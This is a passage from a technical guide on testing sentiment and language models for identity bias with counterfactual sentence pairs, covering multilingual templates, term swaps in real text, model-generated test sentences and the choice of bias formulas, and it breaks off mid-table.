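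A published template can also end up in a model's training. A model trained to do well on a particular test may look unbiased only in that test's exact wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) includes a check for this. The researchers had asked language models to rate places on traits such as the residents' intelligence, and GPT-6 Luna had given almost every place the same rating. They repeated part of the test with a new introduction, paraphrased questions, a coarser scale and a reversed scale. Neither of the two closed models in the check showed less bias in the original wording than in the other versions, so there was no sign that training on the template explained Luna's even ratings.

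### Templates in other languages

In English, Kiritchenko and Mohammad had to change little more than "she" to "her" and "a" to "an". Most other languages need more work. In *Bias Beyond English* (2023), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues adapted the templates to German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese with the help of native speakers.

In Spanish, the word for an emotion often has to agree with the person's gender, so an angry man is "enfadado" and an angry woman is "enfadada". The two sentences in a pair then have to differ in this word as well as in the identity term. In German, the identity term changes with its role in the sentence, so "der Türke" (the Turk) becomes "dem Türken" after "mit" (with). Idiom also causes problems, since Spanish speakers express some emotions only with "to be" and others only with "to have". A literal Chinese version of "found himself in an annoying situation"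 would sound odd, so the Chinese template just means that the person was in the situation. The Japanese templates have separate active and passive forms.

Developing the procedure took about a week, and translation took about four hours per language. The team then read 200 sample sentences in each language, corrected the templates and word lists, and repeated the review and corrections. The finished sets contain between 3,200 and 4,928 gender pairs per language. All but the Chinese set also test for bias against ethnic minorities or immigrants.

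The choice of terms is debatable. Speakers tend to leave the default group unnamed (markedness), so the team usually did the same for the majority group and compared, for example, "the conversation with the Turk" with "the conversation with him". This sounds more natural than naming a German, but the two sentences differ both in who the person is and in whether a nationality is mentioned, and either could cause a difference in sentiment scores.

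The researchers tried out the sets on sentiment models trained on Amazon reviews, with the same amount of data and the same type of model in each language. The models for the other four languages showed more bias than the English ones, but the groups and terms differ between languages, so part of this difference may come from the tests. Within each language, where comparisons are safer, models first trained on a large body of general text were less biased overall than simple models trained only on the reviews. The simple models also made more extreme errors. For example, the simple German model often changed its rating from very positive to very negative when the person in the sentence was changed to a member of a minority.

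Developers often have few labelled reviews in a smaller language, so they train a multilingual model on English reviews and use it for the other language. In their follow-up study, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that this usually made the model more biased than one trained in that language. A phone maker that sells in Spain therefore can't rely on the English test, even if the same model classifies its English and Spanish mail. Someone from Spain translated the Spanish test sentences, so they may not suit customers in Mexico.

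Software can now do much of the translating. *EuroGEST* (2025), a test for gender stereotypes, used Google Translate to translate its templates into 30 languages. Professional translators rated samples 98.8 out of 100 on average, but still found faults in the Catalan, Galician and Italian versions. The pronoun template could not be used in seven of the languages, because they have no gendered pronouns or don't use them in such sentences.

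### Swapping terms in real text

Unlike template sentences, customers' messages often contain stories, spelling mistakes and several complaints at once. To test a model on text like this, the tester collects real messages that mention a person, swaps the identity term and corrects every other word that depends on it. Díaz and colleagues did this by hand with their blog sentences about age, and Prabhakaran and colleagues put different names into the same online comments.

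*BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) automated the building of test sentences. Its program finds names, pronouns and words such as "guy", and works out which of them refer to the same person. If a film reviewer writes about "Jake with all his knowledge of the great outdoors", the program has to change "Jake", "his" and any later "he" together. Software often matches these references incorrectly, so the program keeps a text for the gender test only if it can trace all the references to a single person. This avoids many errors but excludes messages about several people, which are common in customer mail. The program then inserts 30 common American male names and 30 female ones into each remaining text and checks whether the sentiment label changes.

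The researchers tested five types of language model, each trained once on film reviews and once on tweets, and counted the pairs in which the label flipped. They conclude that their program is better at exposing gender bias than the Equity Evaluation Corpus, because it found more such pairs. But it also generated many more sentences. Dividing by their number gives a different picture:

| Models trained on | Test sentences | Number of sentences | Flipped pairs, five models together | Flipped pairs per 100 sentences and model |
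|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Equity Evaluation Corpus | 8,400 | 22,942 | 55 |
| Film reviews | BiasFinder | 153,866 | 42,349 | 5.5 |
| Tweets | Equity Evaluation Corpus | 8,400 | 2,110 | 5.0 |
| Tweets | BiasFinder | 63,104 | 124,417 | 39 |

(The last column is not a percentage, because each sentence belongs to many pairs.) Per sentence, the templates produced ten times as many flips as the real text in models trained on film reviews, but the real text produced about eight times as many as the templates in models trained on tweets. One possible reason is that a single name makes up a much smaller part of a film review than of a tweet.

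A label can also flip because the text has no clear sentiment. One of the paper's examples is a review that calls the film "a piece of crap" and ends with "My score: 10". The model's label changed when the reviewer's "he" became "she", but almost any edit to such a text might change the label.

Clumsy swaps are the other danger, since a model may react to the bad English rather than to the group. Two native speakers rated samples of 384 texts for fluency from 1 to 3. Texts with names from different countries got a perfect 3, those with swapped genders 2.61 and those with swapped occupations 1.77. In one of the occupation texts, the "driver of the tour car" became the "secretary of the tour car". The occupation score is below the scale's midpoint of 2, but Asyrofi and colleagues call it passable because they take the midpoint to be 1.5.

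Some texts can't be swapped. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, changed the gender and first name in patient descriptions. It left out 22 descriptions in which the change would have been medically implausible, such as those of pregnancies and prostate complaints. For the phone maker, a message about a breast pump app would be a similar case.

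If real messages rarely mention a group, the tester can add a mention. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) did this with 3,000 customer service transcripts to test whether language models that grade service staff are influenced by the employee's identity. Besides swapping names and pronouns, they inserted remarks, for example that the employee uses a screen reader. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then checked whether each new transcript kept its original meaning. If it didn't, the program discarded it and tried again, up to three times.

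Across 18 models, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no judgments flipped. These figures also cover changes unrelated to identity groups, such as the employee's politeness and earlier grades, so they don't measure discrimination alone. The method suits a company with a large archive, but outsiders can't inspect the pairs because the transcripts belong to the researchers' employer, which can't release them.

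### Sentences written by a language model

Within minutes, a language model can write hundreds of varied sentences about groups that hardly appear in the company's mail, but it needs precise instructions. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that instructions written as a single block of text produced isolated sentences instead of pairs. Numbered steps and a worked example solved the problem.

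Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, developed a fuller procedure specifically for sentiment models. They used two language models that were already old at the time, ChatGPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3-8B. The procedure runs like this:

1. The tester enters a type of bias and the groups, such as "gender: he, she".
2. The language model lists ideas that people stereotypically associate with each group, such as "leader" for "he" and "homemaker" for "she".
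3. After seeing a few examples, it writes sentences that combine a group with one of these ideas and express a sentiment.
4. It rewrites each sentence for every other group on the list, with the instruction to change nothing else.
5. It varies the sentences. One prompt asks for different words, another for a different sentence structure with some added context, and a third for 20 sentences on new topics. The model then makes versions for the other groups again.

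The prompt that asks for different words also asks for two versions with the opposite sentiment. These were needed because 78% to 93% of the first sentences were positive, and a test made only of praise can't show how a model treats complaints.

With ChatGPT, the procedure produced 5,898 test cases, each a set of sentences that differ in the group they mention. The sentences average 22 words, against 7 in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The test cases cover age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender and race. The researchers ran them on 14 sentiment models from Hugging Face and counted a test case as failed if the label changed or the scores differed by more than 0.2. They also tested the models in the same way with the Equity Evaluation Corpus and with CrowS-Pairs, which crowdworkers wrote.

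| Test set | Failed gender cases | Failed race cases |
|---|---|---|
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| BTC-SAM | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 13.4% | 12.9% |

For gender, the generated sentences produced only slightly more failures than the templates from 2018. The comparison for race, where the difference looks larger, isn't fair because the generated cases have more chances to fail. A race case in BTC-SAM can have up to five versions and fails if any two of them get different results, which gives it up to ten chances of failure, while a case from the Equity Evaluation Corpus has two versions and one chance. A high failure rate also doesn't by itself show that test sentences are good, because bad pairs raise it too. For instance, CrowS-Pairs matches a sentence about Asians with slanted eyes with one that says the same of white people.

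The stronger argument for BTC-SAM is that its varied sentences revealed gaps that plainer ones had missed. A sentence beginning "She immersed herself in coding" showed no gap, but one beginning "Immersed in coding, she effortlessly created intricate algorithms" did. On average, 118 first-draft cases failed per sentiment model, along with 51 reworded cases and 8 restructured cases whose first drafts had passed.

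These extra failures are real, but they come from many attempts, since the set contains 3,575 cases with different words and 873 with a different structure. Some of the variants also differ in meaning from the first draft. Seshadri and colleagues found that rewording can remove a gap as easily as create one, so any single wording, whoever wrote it, is best treated as a small sample of the model's behaviour.

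Quality control was the hard part. If the language model had written a sentence without any identity term, the versions for different groups came out identical, so a program could remove them. Automatic filtering removed 1,279 cases, about 18%, and two of the researchers then read the rest and removed 635 more. (The paper gives a total of 2,248 discarded cases, which is more than these two figures add up to.)

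Some bad pairs still got through, including two in the paper's appendix, which lists test cases that more than one sentiment model failed. One pairs a pastor enjoying soup at a church during a Ramadan celebration with an imam enjoying biryani at a mosque. Another pairs a halal deli in New York famous for its biryani with one in Manhattan famous for its soup. The second pair doesn't name a religious group. In both pairs the food changes along with other details, and scoring soup differently from biryani is not evidence of religious bias.

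A safer method is to let the language model write only the frame. For *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each task, each with a slot for a politician, country or company. The rest of the sentence had to determine the correct answer. For example, "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties" describes a conflict of interest whoever X is. Because a program fills the slot, the two sentences of a pair can't differ anywhere else.

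They also checked whether the generated sentences give the same results as real text. They took news articles, tweets, financial texts and statements from a fact-checking collection, replaced the names with slots, and computed a bias score for each name on the real and the generated sentences. The two sets of scores correlated strongly, from 0.74 to 0.98 in the main results, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

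This is the best evidence so far that generated sentences can replace real ones, but it has limits. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten some of the real sentences to remove revealing details, which may have made them more like the generated ones. The study tested well-known names rather than words like "deaf" or "Muslim". A high correlation shows that the same names do well or badly in both kinds of text, but the gaps could still differ in size. A developer with a bias threshold of 0.05 needs to know that size, and measuring it requires some real messages.

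### Combining the sources

The phone maker could use all three sources for its 20 terms. Thirty templates in three wordings each would make 30 × 3 × 20 = 1,800 sentences. A language model could suggest situations for the templates, such as a lost parcel, a cracked screen or a gift for a relative. Employees would then read the 90 wordings, which is much less work than reading every sentence, and strike out the terms that don't fit each one. They could also pick 200 real messages that mention one of the groups and swap the terms by hand.

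The company should report the results for each source separately. If it pooled them, the 1,800 template sentences would far outweigh the real messages, and the average could hide a gap that occurs only in long, untidy mail. It should also keep some frames out of any published test set so that it can later check whether a new model has merely learned the public ones.

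## Turning score differences into a bias figure

Running the test sentences through the model produces a table of scores. The phone maker's table has 90 rows, one for each wording, and 20 columns, one for each term. Before the company can compare the model with a bias threshold, it has to reduce the table to a few figures. Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas for this, and the same model can look harmless under one and badly biased under another.

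An invented example with four sentences shows how the bias figures differ. The model's scores run from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the company labels a text "positive" if it scores at least 0.5. The tester compares the other terms with term A, the reference.

| Sentence | Term A | Term B | Term C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
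| 4 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

### Signed gaps

The most direct figure is the mean signed gap, which is the average score gap (term minus reference) with the plus and minus signs kept:

signed gap of B = (−0.08 − 0.02 − 0.12 − 0.02) ÷ 4 = −0.06

signed gap of C = (−0.02 + 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.01) ÷ 4 = −0.0075

The minus sign shows that sentences with B score lower than the same sentences with A. If the bias threshold is 0.05, B exceeds it and C is well within it.

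Prabhakaran and colleagues use the same calculation on real text and call the result Perturbation Score Sensitivity:

ScoreSens(n) = average over all texts x of [f(xₙ) − f(x)]

Here f is the model's score, x is the original text and xₙ is the same text with the name n put in. If the four sentences were real messages that had originally contained term A, the sensitivity would be −0.06 for B and −0.0075 for C.

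Some models return a probability for each label instead of a score. Elbouanani and colleagues give each label a weight, multiply it by the label's probability and add up the results. With weights of 1 for "positive", 0 for "neutral" and −1 for "negative", a text with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. This avoids mistaking the model's confidence in its top label for a measure of sentiment.

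A signed average can hide differences because those in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a fourth term, D, scores 0.62, 0.80, 0.71 and 0.02. Two of these scores are 0.10 above the corresponding scores for A and two are 0.10 below, so the signed gap is zero. This happened in some of the emotion systems tested with the Equity Evaluation Corpus, and it still happens with current language models. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten current models. In two of the tests, large effects on single questions cancelled out within each model, leaving a low net score.

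Reporting a separate figure for each group solves only part of this problem. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a test of Dutch language models for bias against LGBTQ+ people, counts how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to its counterpart. An overall result of 50% can mean either that the model has no preference or that strong preferences about different identities cancel out, so the study also reports a score for each identity. Separate scores would not help with term D, where the cancellation happens within a single term.

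### Unsigned gaps

If the tester drops the minus signs before averaging, nothing can cancel. The best-known figure of this kind is the counterfactual token fairness gap of Garg and colleagues. For a single text it is

CF gap(x) = average over all swapped versions x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

and for a test set it is the average over all texts. If sentence 1 originally contained A, its gap is (0.08 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.05. The other three sentences have gaps of 0.015, 0.065 and 0.015, so the overall figure is 0.036. For term D alone it would be 0.10.

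The result depends on which term the original text contained. If the four sentences had originally contained B, the overall gap would be 0.056, because B is the outlier and every comparison would involve it. A template has no original term, so it makes more sense to average over all pairs of terms, which gives 0.042 here. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues use this version, which they call "mean absolute score difference", in their audit of customer service transcripts.

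An average can also hide extreme pairs. Garg and colleagues' toxicity classifier had a mean gap of 0.14 on harmless forum comments of up to ten words, but it gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Their formal definition of fairness is stricter than an average because it requires every pair to stay within a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.1, the model in the example fails because sentence 3 differs by 0.12 between A and B, even though the average of 0.036 is well below the limit. A tester should therefore note the largest gap along with the average.

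An unsigned gap can't show which group is at a disadvantage. It also counts every small variation in the scores as bias, so it is almost never zero.

### Deviation and range

Prabhakaran and colleagues have two further figures, which need no reference term:

ScoreDev = average over all texts of the standard deviation of the scores across terms

ScoreRange = average over all texts of (highest score − lowest score)

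The scores for terms A, B and C have ranges of 0.08, 0.03, 0.12 and 0.02 in the four sentences, so the mean range is 0.0625. The mean deviation is 0.027. Both figures are a quick check on whether the choice of term affects the score, but neither identifies the term that scores low.

The range has a further drawback, which is that it grows with the number of terms. A longer list gives more chances of an unusually high or low score, even if no term has any consistent effect. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, a test of language models that assess job applicants, borrowers and patients, calculated by how much. If all the scores come from the same normal distribution, the expected range compared with that for two terms is

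| Number of terms | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected range (two terms = 1) | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.25 | 2.73 |

They learned this from a mistake in an earlier draft, where they compared the range over six groups with the difference between two runs of the same input. The range was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for a substantial disparity, although the expected ratio with no disparity is 2.25.

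The failure rate also rises with the number of versions of a sentence if a tester counts a failure whenever they don't all get the same label. If a model gives a rare label at random to one text in ten, two versions get different labels in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, but six versions don't all get the same label in 1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶ = 47%. So the phone maker can compare the ranges for two of its axes, which have four terms each, but not the range for one axis with the range for all 20 terms.

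### Label flips and label distance

A customer notices the letter that arrives, not the score behind it, so the company also needs a figure for labels. The flip rate is

flip rate of B = texts whose label changes when B replaces A ÷ all texts

At the cut-off of 0.5, sentences 1 and 3 are positive with A and negative with B, so the flip rate for B is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%. The flip rate for C is zero, but sentence 1 scores exactly 0.50 with C, so its label would also flip if the company required a score above 0.5 for a positive label.

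The flip rate depends heavily on the cut-off. None of B's labels flip at 0.4, two flip at 0.5 and one flips at 0.55, while the signed gap is −0.06 at all three. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports similar instability in machine learning more generally, where fairness verdicts changed with the cut-off and with the formula. A tester should calculate the rate at the cut-off the company uses, and slightly above and below it.

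Flip rates usually combine flips in both directions. For instance, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on software that shortlists job applicants, counts applicants who drop off the shortlist together with those who get onto it. It also reports the mean signed score shift, which gives some indication of direction, and a margin of error for each figure. But the two kinds of flip are easy to count separately, and reporting that both of B's flips go from positive to negative is more informative than reporting "50%".

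Prabhakaran and colleagues' label distance leaves out the texts that don't get the label in question in either version:

label distance of n = 1 − (texts labelled positive in both versions ÷ texts labelled positive in at least one version)

With A, sentences 1, 2 and 3 are positive. With B, only sentence 2 is, so the distance is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. For C it is 0. The researchers average the distance over all names, which gives 0.33 here. If the test also contained 96 complaints that were labelled negative with every term, B's flip rate would fall from 50% to 2%, but its label distance would still be 0.67. The label distance therefore suits rare labels such as "toxic", where the flip rate is low simply because most texts are far from the cut-off.

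### Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis

Prabhakaran and colleagues call their method Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis. They tried it on a sentiment model, with scores from −1 to 1, and a toxicity model, with scores from 0 to 1. They drew 1,000 random online comments from each of four sources: Facebook posts by politicians, Facebook posts by other public figures, Reddit, and the forums of the fitness site Fitocracy. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", with a balance of male and female pronouns.

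The researchers replaced one pronoun in each comment with names of controversial public figures, whom they identified by how often people edit their Wikipedia pages. They chose comments with pronouns because a sample of comments that already named someone would have leaned towards the topics and cultures associated with those names.

| Comments | Sentiment: range | Sentiment: deviation | Toxicity: range | Toxicity: deviation |
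|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, public figures | 0.420 | 0.083 | 0.118 | 0.025 |
| Reddit | 0.376 | 0.072 | 0.107 | 0.022 |
| Fitocracy | 0.364 | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.022 |
| Facebook, politicians | 0.360 | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.022 |

In an average comment, the choice of name could move the sentiment score by 0.36 to 0.42. The researchers conclude that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names than the toxicity model. The sentiment model's ranges are about three and a half times as large, but its scale is twice as wide. Adjusted for scale, its ranges are still 1.7 to 1.8 times as large, so the conclusion holds, but the difference is smaller than the table suggests.

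For the toxicity model on Reddit comments, the researchers also report the signed sensitivity of each name. Some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Politicians and actors tended to score as more toxic than musicians and athletes. The gap between the highest and lowest names is roughly 0.05, half the mean range of 0.107 for the same comments. The two figures would be equal if the same names were highest and lowest in every comment. So about half of the range comes from names that score high in one comment and low in another, rather than from a consistent bias for or against anyone.

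Names affected scores less in comments that were already very toxic (the correlation between a comment's original score and the size of the change was −0.48). Even so, the toxicity model's label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40 across the cut-offs, and it stayed high even when the cut-off was high. The researchers take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label because of a name. The percentage is approximate because the formula divides by the number of comments labelled toxic in either version. It also leaves out comments labelled harmless in both versions, which may be far more numerous.

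These numbers are a poor guide to how ordinary names would affect scores, since the researchers picked controversial people to make the effect visible. The baseline is a pronoun, so each name's sensitivity also includes the effect of naming anyone at all. Only a comparison between names removes this. The method is more widely useful than the numbers because it needs no labelled texts, so the phone maker could apply it directly to messages from its own archive.

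### Error rates on labelled text

The figures so far compare the model's scores only with each other, so a model that misread every version of a sentence in the same way would get a perfect result. If people have labelled the texts with the correct sentiment, the tester can also compare how often the model is wrong on texts that mention each group.

Suppose that sentences 1 to 3 are praise and sentence 4 is a complaint. With A and C the model recognises all three pieces of praise, and with B only one. Garg and colleagues average the differences between such rates over all pairs of terms, which gives (0.67 + 0 + 0.67) ÷ 3 = 0.44. Another common figure, which the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes, compares each term's false positive rate with the overall rate:

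false positive equality difference = sum over all terms t of |FPR − FPRₜ|

In toxicity work, a false positive is a harmless comment that the model labels as toxic. A matching formula uses false negatives, which in the example are pieces of praise that the model labels as negative. The overall false negative rate is 2 out of 9, or 0.22, and the groups' differences from it add up to 0.22 + 0.44 + 0.22 = 0.89 (from unrounded rates).

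Garg and colleagues note that a model can pass a test for equal error rates and completely fail a test with counterfactual pairs, or the reverse. If the phone maker's Muslim customers all wrote about a prayer-time app and its Christian customers all wrote about a hymn app, a model could read every message correctly, and so have equal error rates, but misread the messages when a tester swapped the identity terms. Another model could have a counterfactual gap of zero because it gave both versions of every message the same score, yet be right only about the hymn app and misread the Muslim customers' messages.

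Error rates depend on the cut-off, just as flip rates do. To avoid this, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, built three figures on the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model puts texts in order. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a model that guesses has 0.5. The three figures differ in whether the texts mention the group (the "subgroup") or not (the "background"):

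| Figure | Positive texts | Negative texts | What a low value means for a sentiment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The model confuses praise and complaints when the group comes up |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Don't mention it | Mention it | Complaints that mention the group score above other people's praise |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Mention it | Don't mention it | Praise that mentions the group scores below other people's complaints |

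Borkan and colleagues work on toxicity, where "positive" means toxic. The usual fault there is that harmless comments about a group score too high, which lowers the BPSN AUC. In a sentiment model the usual fault is a score that is too low, so a tester who uses these figures should look at the BNSP AUC first.

For term B in the example, all three figures are a perfect 1 because even the lowest-scoring praise (0.44) is above the highest-scoring complaint (0.12). The company could solve its problem by moving the cut-off to 0.3. But as long as the cut-off stays at 0.5, half of B's labels flip, and none of the three figures reflects this.

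To detect such smaller shifts, Borkan and colleagues add a signed figure, the average equality gap:

positive average equality gap = ½ − P(background positive text scores higher than subgroup positive text)

The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and a value below zero means that the group's texts tend to score lower. If B is the group and A and C are the background, there are 18 ways to pair a piece of praise from each side. The background text scores higher in 14 of them, so the gap is 0.5 − 0.78 = −0.28. The same formula for negative texts gives −0.5 for the complaints, the lowest possible value, although their scores differ by only 0.01 or 0.02. The gap measures how often the group scores lower, not by how much, so the phone maker can't compare it with a bias threshold of 0.05.

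Borkan and colleagues calculated the five figures for two versions of Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Google had trained the later version to be less biased. On about 77,000 template sentences with 50 identity terms, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". The 0.43 means that, in the first version, a harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" usually scored as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it. But the average equality gap for harmless sentences with "gay" barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47. After the retraining, most of these sentences scored below the toxic ones but still above almost all other harmless sentences, so a developer would need both figures to see the improvement and the remaining bias.

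The researchers also had people label 1.8 million real comments for toxicity, and 450,000 of them for the identities they mention. Of the comments about gay people, 28% were toxic, against 8% overall. The three AUC figures are robust to such imbalances, but the same team's earlier figure, the pinned AUC, was not. Their *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) warns that it can obscure bias when the mix of toxic and harmless texts differs between groups. Results on the real comments were lower and more varied than on the templates. The later version of Perspective was clearly better for most identities on short comments, but results changed much less when comments of all lengths were included.

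None of the five figures detects when a group's scores are merely more spread out, with some higher and some lower than they should be. The averages stay the same, and every text may still be classified correctly. An unsigned gap on counterfactual pairs would reveal the problem.

### How the formula can mislead

In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) surveyed 146 papers and collected 26 formulas that compare groups. They showed that 22 of these are variants of three general forms. Each variant combines a base measurement, such as a score or an error rate, with a way of comparing it across groups, such as a difference or a ratio.

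| General form | Calculation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Average of the differences between every two groups | Gap in the share of praise recognised |
| Background comparison | Difference between each group and a baseline, often averaged over the groups | Score sensitivity, counterfactual token fairness gap, false positive equality difference |
| Multi-group comparison | One measure of spread over all groups at once | Score deviation, score range |

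All three forms can either compare separate sets of texts about each group, or compare the versions of each sentence and then average over the sentences. Four formulas don't fit any of these forms, including the label distance and the BPSN and BNSP AUCs.

To see how much the choice of formula matters, Czarnowska and colleagues applied the formulas to two sentiment models and a model that finds names in text, all based on RoBERTa. They tested the sentiment models for bias on seven attributes (gender, sexual orientation, religion, nationality, race, age and disability), using 60 templates for each, split equally among positive, neutral and negative. Disability showed the most bias and nationality the least, but the results varied with the formula, for reasons a tester can anticipate.

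Normalisation means dividing a sum by the number of things in it. The false positive equality difference is an unnormalised sum over groups, so it grows with the number of groups. If every group deviates by 0.02, three groups add up to 0.06 and 13 groups to 0.26. This study had 13 disability groups and three age groups, so part of disability's lead in the unnormalised figures comes from having more groups. Czarnowska and colleagues recalculated these figures with the correct divisor and got much lower values. They stress normalisation because several papers rely on the sums alone.

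Dividing by the spread of the scores causes a different problem, because it removes the size of the gap. Elbouanani and colleagues take each name's score in a sentence, subtract the average over all names and divide by the standard deviation. This gives B −1.41 in sentence 3, where it is 0.12 below A, and −1.22 in sentence 4, where it is only 0.02 below A. The method is sensible for ranking hundreds of politicians across different tasks, as they did, but it doesn't show how large the differences are. Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, has the same problem. For C compared with A, it is −0.6, by convention a medium effect, although the mean gap is less than 0.01. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models rate tweets in African American and standard American English, therefore reports the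 unsigned counterfactual gap next to Cohen's d.

Ratios make differences between small rates look larger and differences between large rates look smaller. If a model misclassifies 1% of the praise that mentions men and 3% of the praise that mentions women, the ratio is 3 and the difference is two percentage points. If the rates are 80% and 95%, the ratio is only 1.2, but the difference is 15 points. A ratio is hard to interpret unless the two rates appear beside it.

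Averaging over groups dilutes a fault that affects only one of them. With 13 groups, a gap of 0.13 for one and none for the others makes an average of 0.01. Some researchers use a different kind of average to limit this. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) combines the AUCs of nine identity groups with a power mean:

combined figure = (average of AUCᵖ)^(1/p)

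A power mean with a negative exponent p gives more weight to low values. For eight groups with an AUC of 0.95 and one with 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91, while the power mean with p = −5 is 0.83. The power mean is better if a developer needs a single number, but it doesn't show which group has the problem. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend reporting every group separately whenever possible.

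Unsigned figures can mislead readers about which group is at a disadvantage. Of the 15 formulas in the study that can handle more than two groups, only the two average equality gaps have a sign. In the gender test, the group that stood out most was "cis", people whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. The sign showed that the model rated texts about them as less positive. Without it, many readers would have assumed that the gap disadvantaged trans people. The result also depended on the base measurement. The gap for this group was large in false negatives but absent in false positives, so the bias was confined to positive texts.

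Even a sound figure is hard to compare with one from a different test. In Guey and colleagues' study, eight of the ten tests detected bias about gender and occupations, but their rankings of the models by bias matched no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The direction of bias also differed. Tests that forced a choice mostly favoured women, while freely written texts tended to follow the usual stereotypes. The ranking covered only nine models, with 12 to 40 questions per test, so the study may have missed weak agreement. Still, to find out which of two models is less biased, a developer should test both with the same sentences and formula rather than compare published figures from different tests.

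### Choosing a small set

Czarnowska and colleagues advise against reporting every available figure. They suggest letting the question determine the figure's general form, then choosing the base measurement according to the harm, and then settling the remaining details. They also recommend reporting at least one figure based on the model's scores or probabilities and one based on its labels. High accuracy cannot replace either figure, since Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that more accurate models were not consistently fairer among the 18 language models they tested.

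For the phone maker, the procedure could look like this:

1. State the question. The company wants to know whether any term on its list lowers the score compared with the default term of the same axis, such as "deaf" compared with "hearing". This calls for a background comparison, with the default term as the baseline.
2. Calculate the mean signed gap for each term, in the units of the model's own score, so that the result is directly comparable with the bias threshold.
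3. Put the mean unsigned gap beside it. If it is much larger than the signed gap, the differences go in both directions and partly cancel out.
4. Count the label flips for each term at the company's real cut-off, separately for each direction. A flip from positive to negative matters more here, given the harm in the company's written requirement.
5. Report every term on its own line, with separate tables for templates and real messages. If management wants one number, give the worst result and name the term it belongs to.

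The company should write down the formulas, the reference terms and the cut-off before it runs the test. There are so many formulas that it could otherwise find one that makes almost any model look good. It also needs a separate statistical test to check whether a gap could be due to chance.

For the invented scores, including term D, the report would be short:

| Term (compared with A) | Mean signed gap | Mean unsigned gap | Flips from positive to negative | Flips from negative to positive |
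|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.06 | 0.06 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| C | −0.0075 | 0.0125 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| D | 0 | 0.10 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Term B exceeds a bias threshold of 0.05 and flips half the labels, always to the customer's disadvantage. Term D has a signed gap of zero and flips no labels, so only its unsigned gap shows that its score is off by 0.10 in every sentence. The tester would have to read those four sentences to find out why.

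## Telling an identity effect from noise and unusual wording

Term B in the invented example scores 0.06 lower than term A on average, but this doesn't show that the model reacts to the group, because swapping the terms can change more than the identity. The new word may be rarer than the old one, or it may name a group that writers don't usually name. The model may also be so unstable that almost any edit changes its output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use a term from causal inference and call such a swap a compound treatment, because it combines the identity with the words that express it. To separate the two, a tester needs control sentences that contain the suspected cause, such as a rarer word, but don't change the identity.

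Controls cannot correct for a badly built pair, so the tester should first read the pairs with the largest gaps. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) criticised four published test sets, including CrowS-Pairs, for badly built pairs. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the faults as poor definitions, misalignment and failures of logic, and adds that the critique did not measure how much they distort the results. The generated pair that changed soup to biryani as well as changing the religion has this kind of fault.

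### Markedness and the word "White"

Because of markedness, American writers mention a "Black president" but usually call a white one just "the president". Language models learn from such text, so they seldom meet the phrase "White president". Templates, on the other hand, contain "White" wherever they contain "Black". Kohankhaki and colleagues suspected that this mismatch distorts bias tests. They filled three sets of templates with words for six groups (African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White):

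| Set | Content | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
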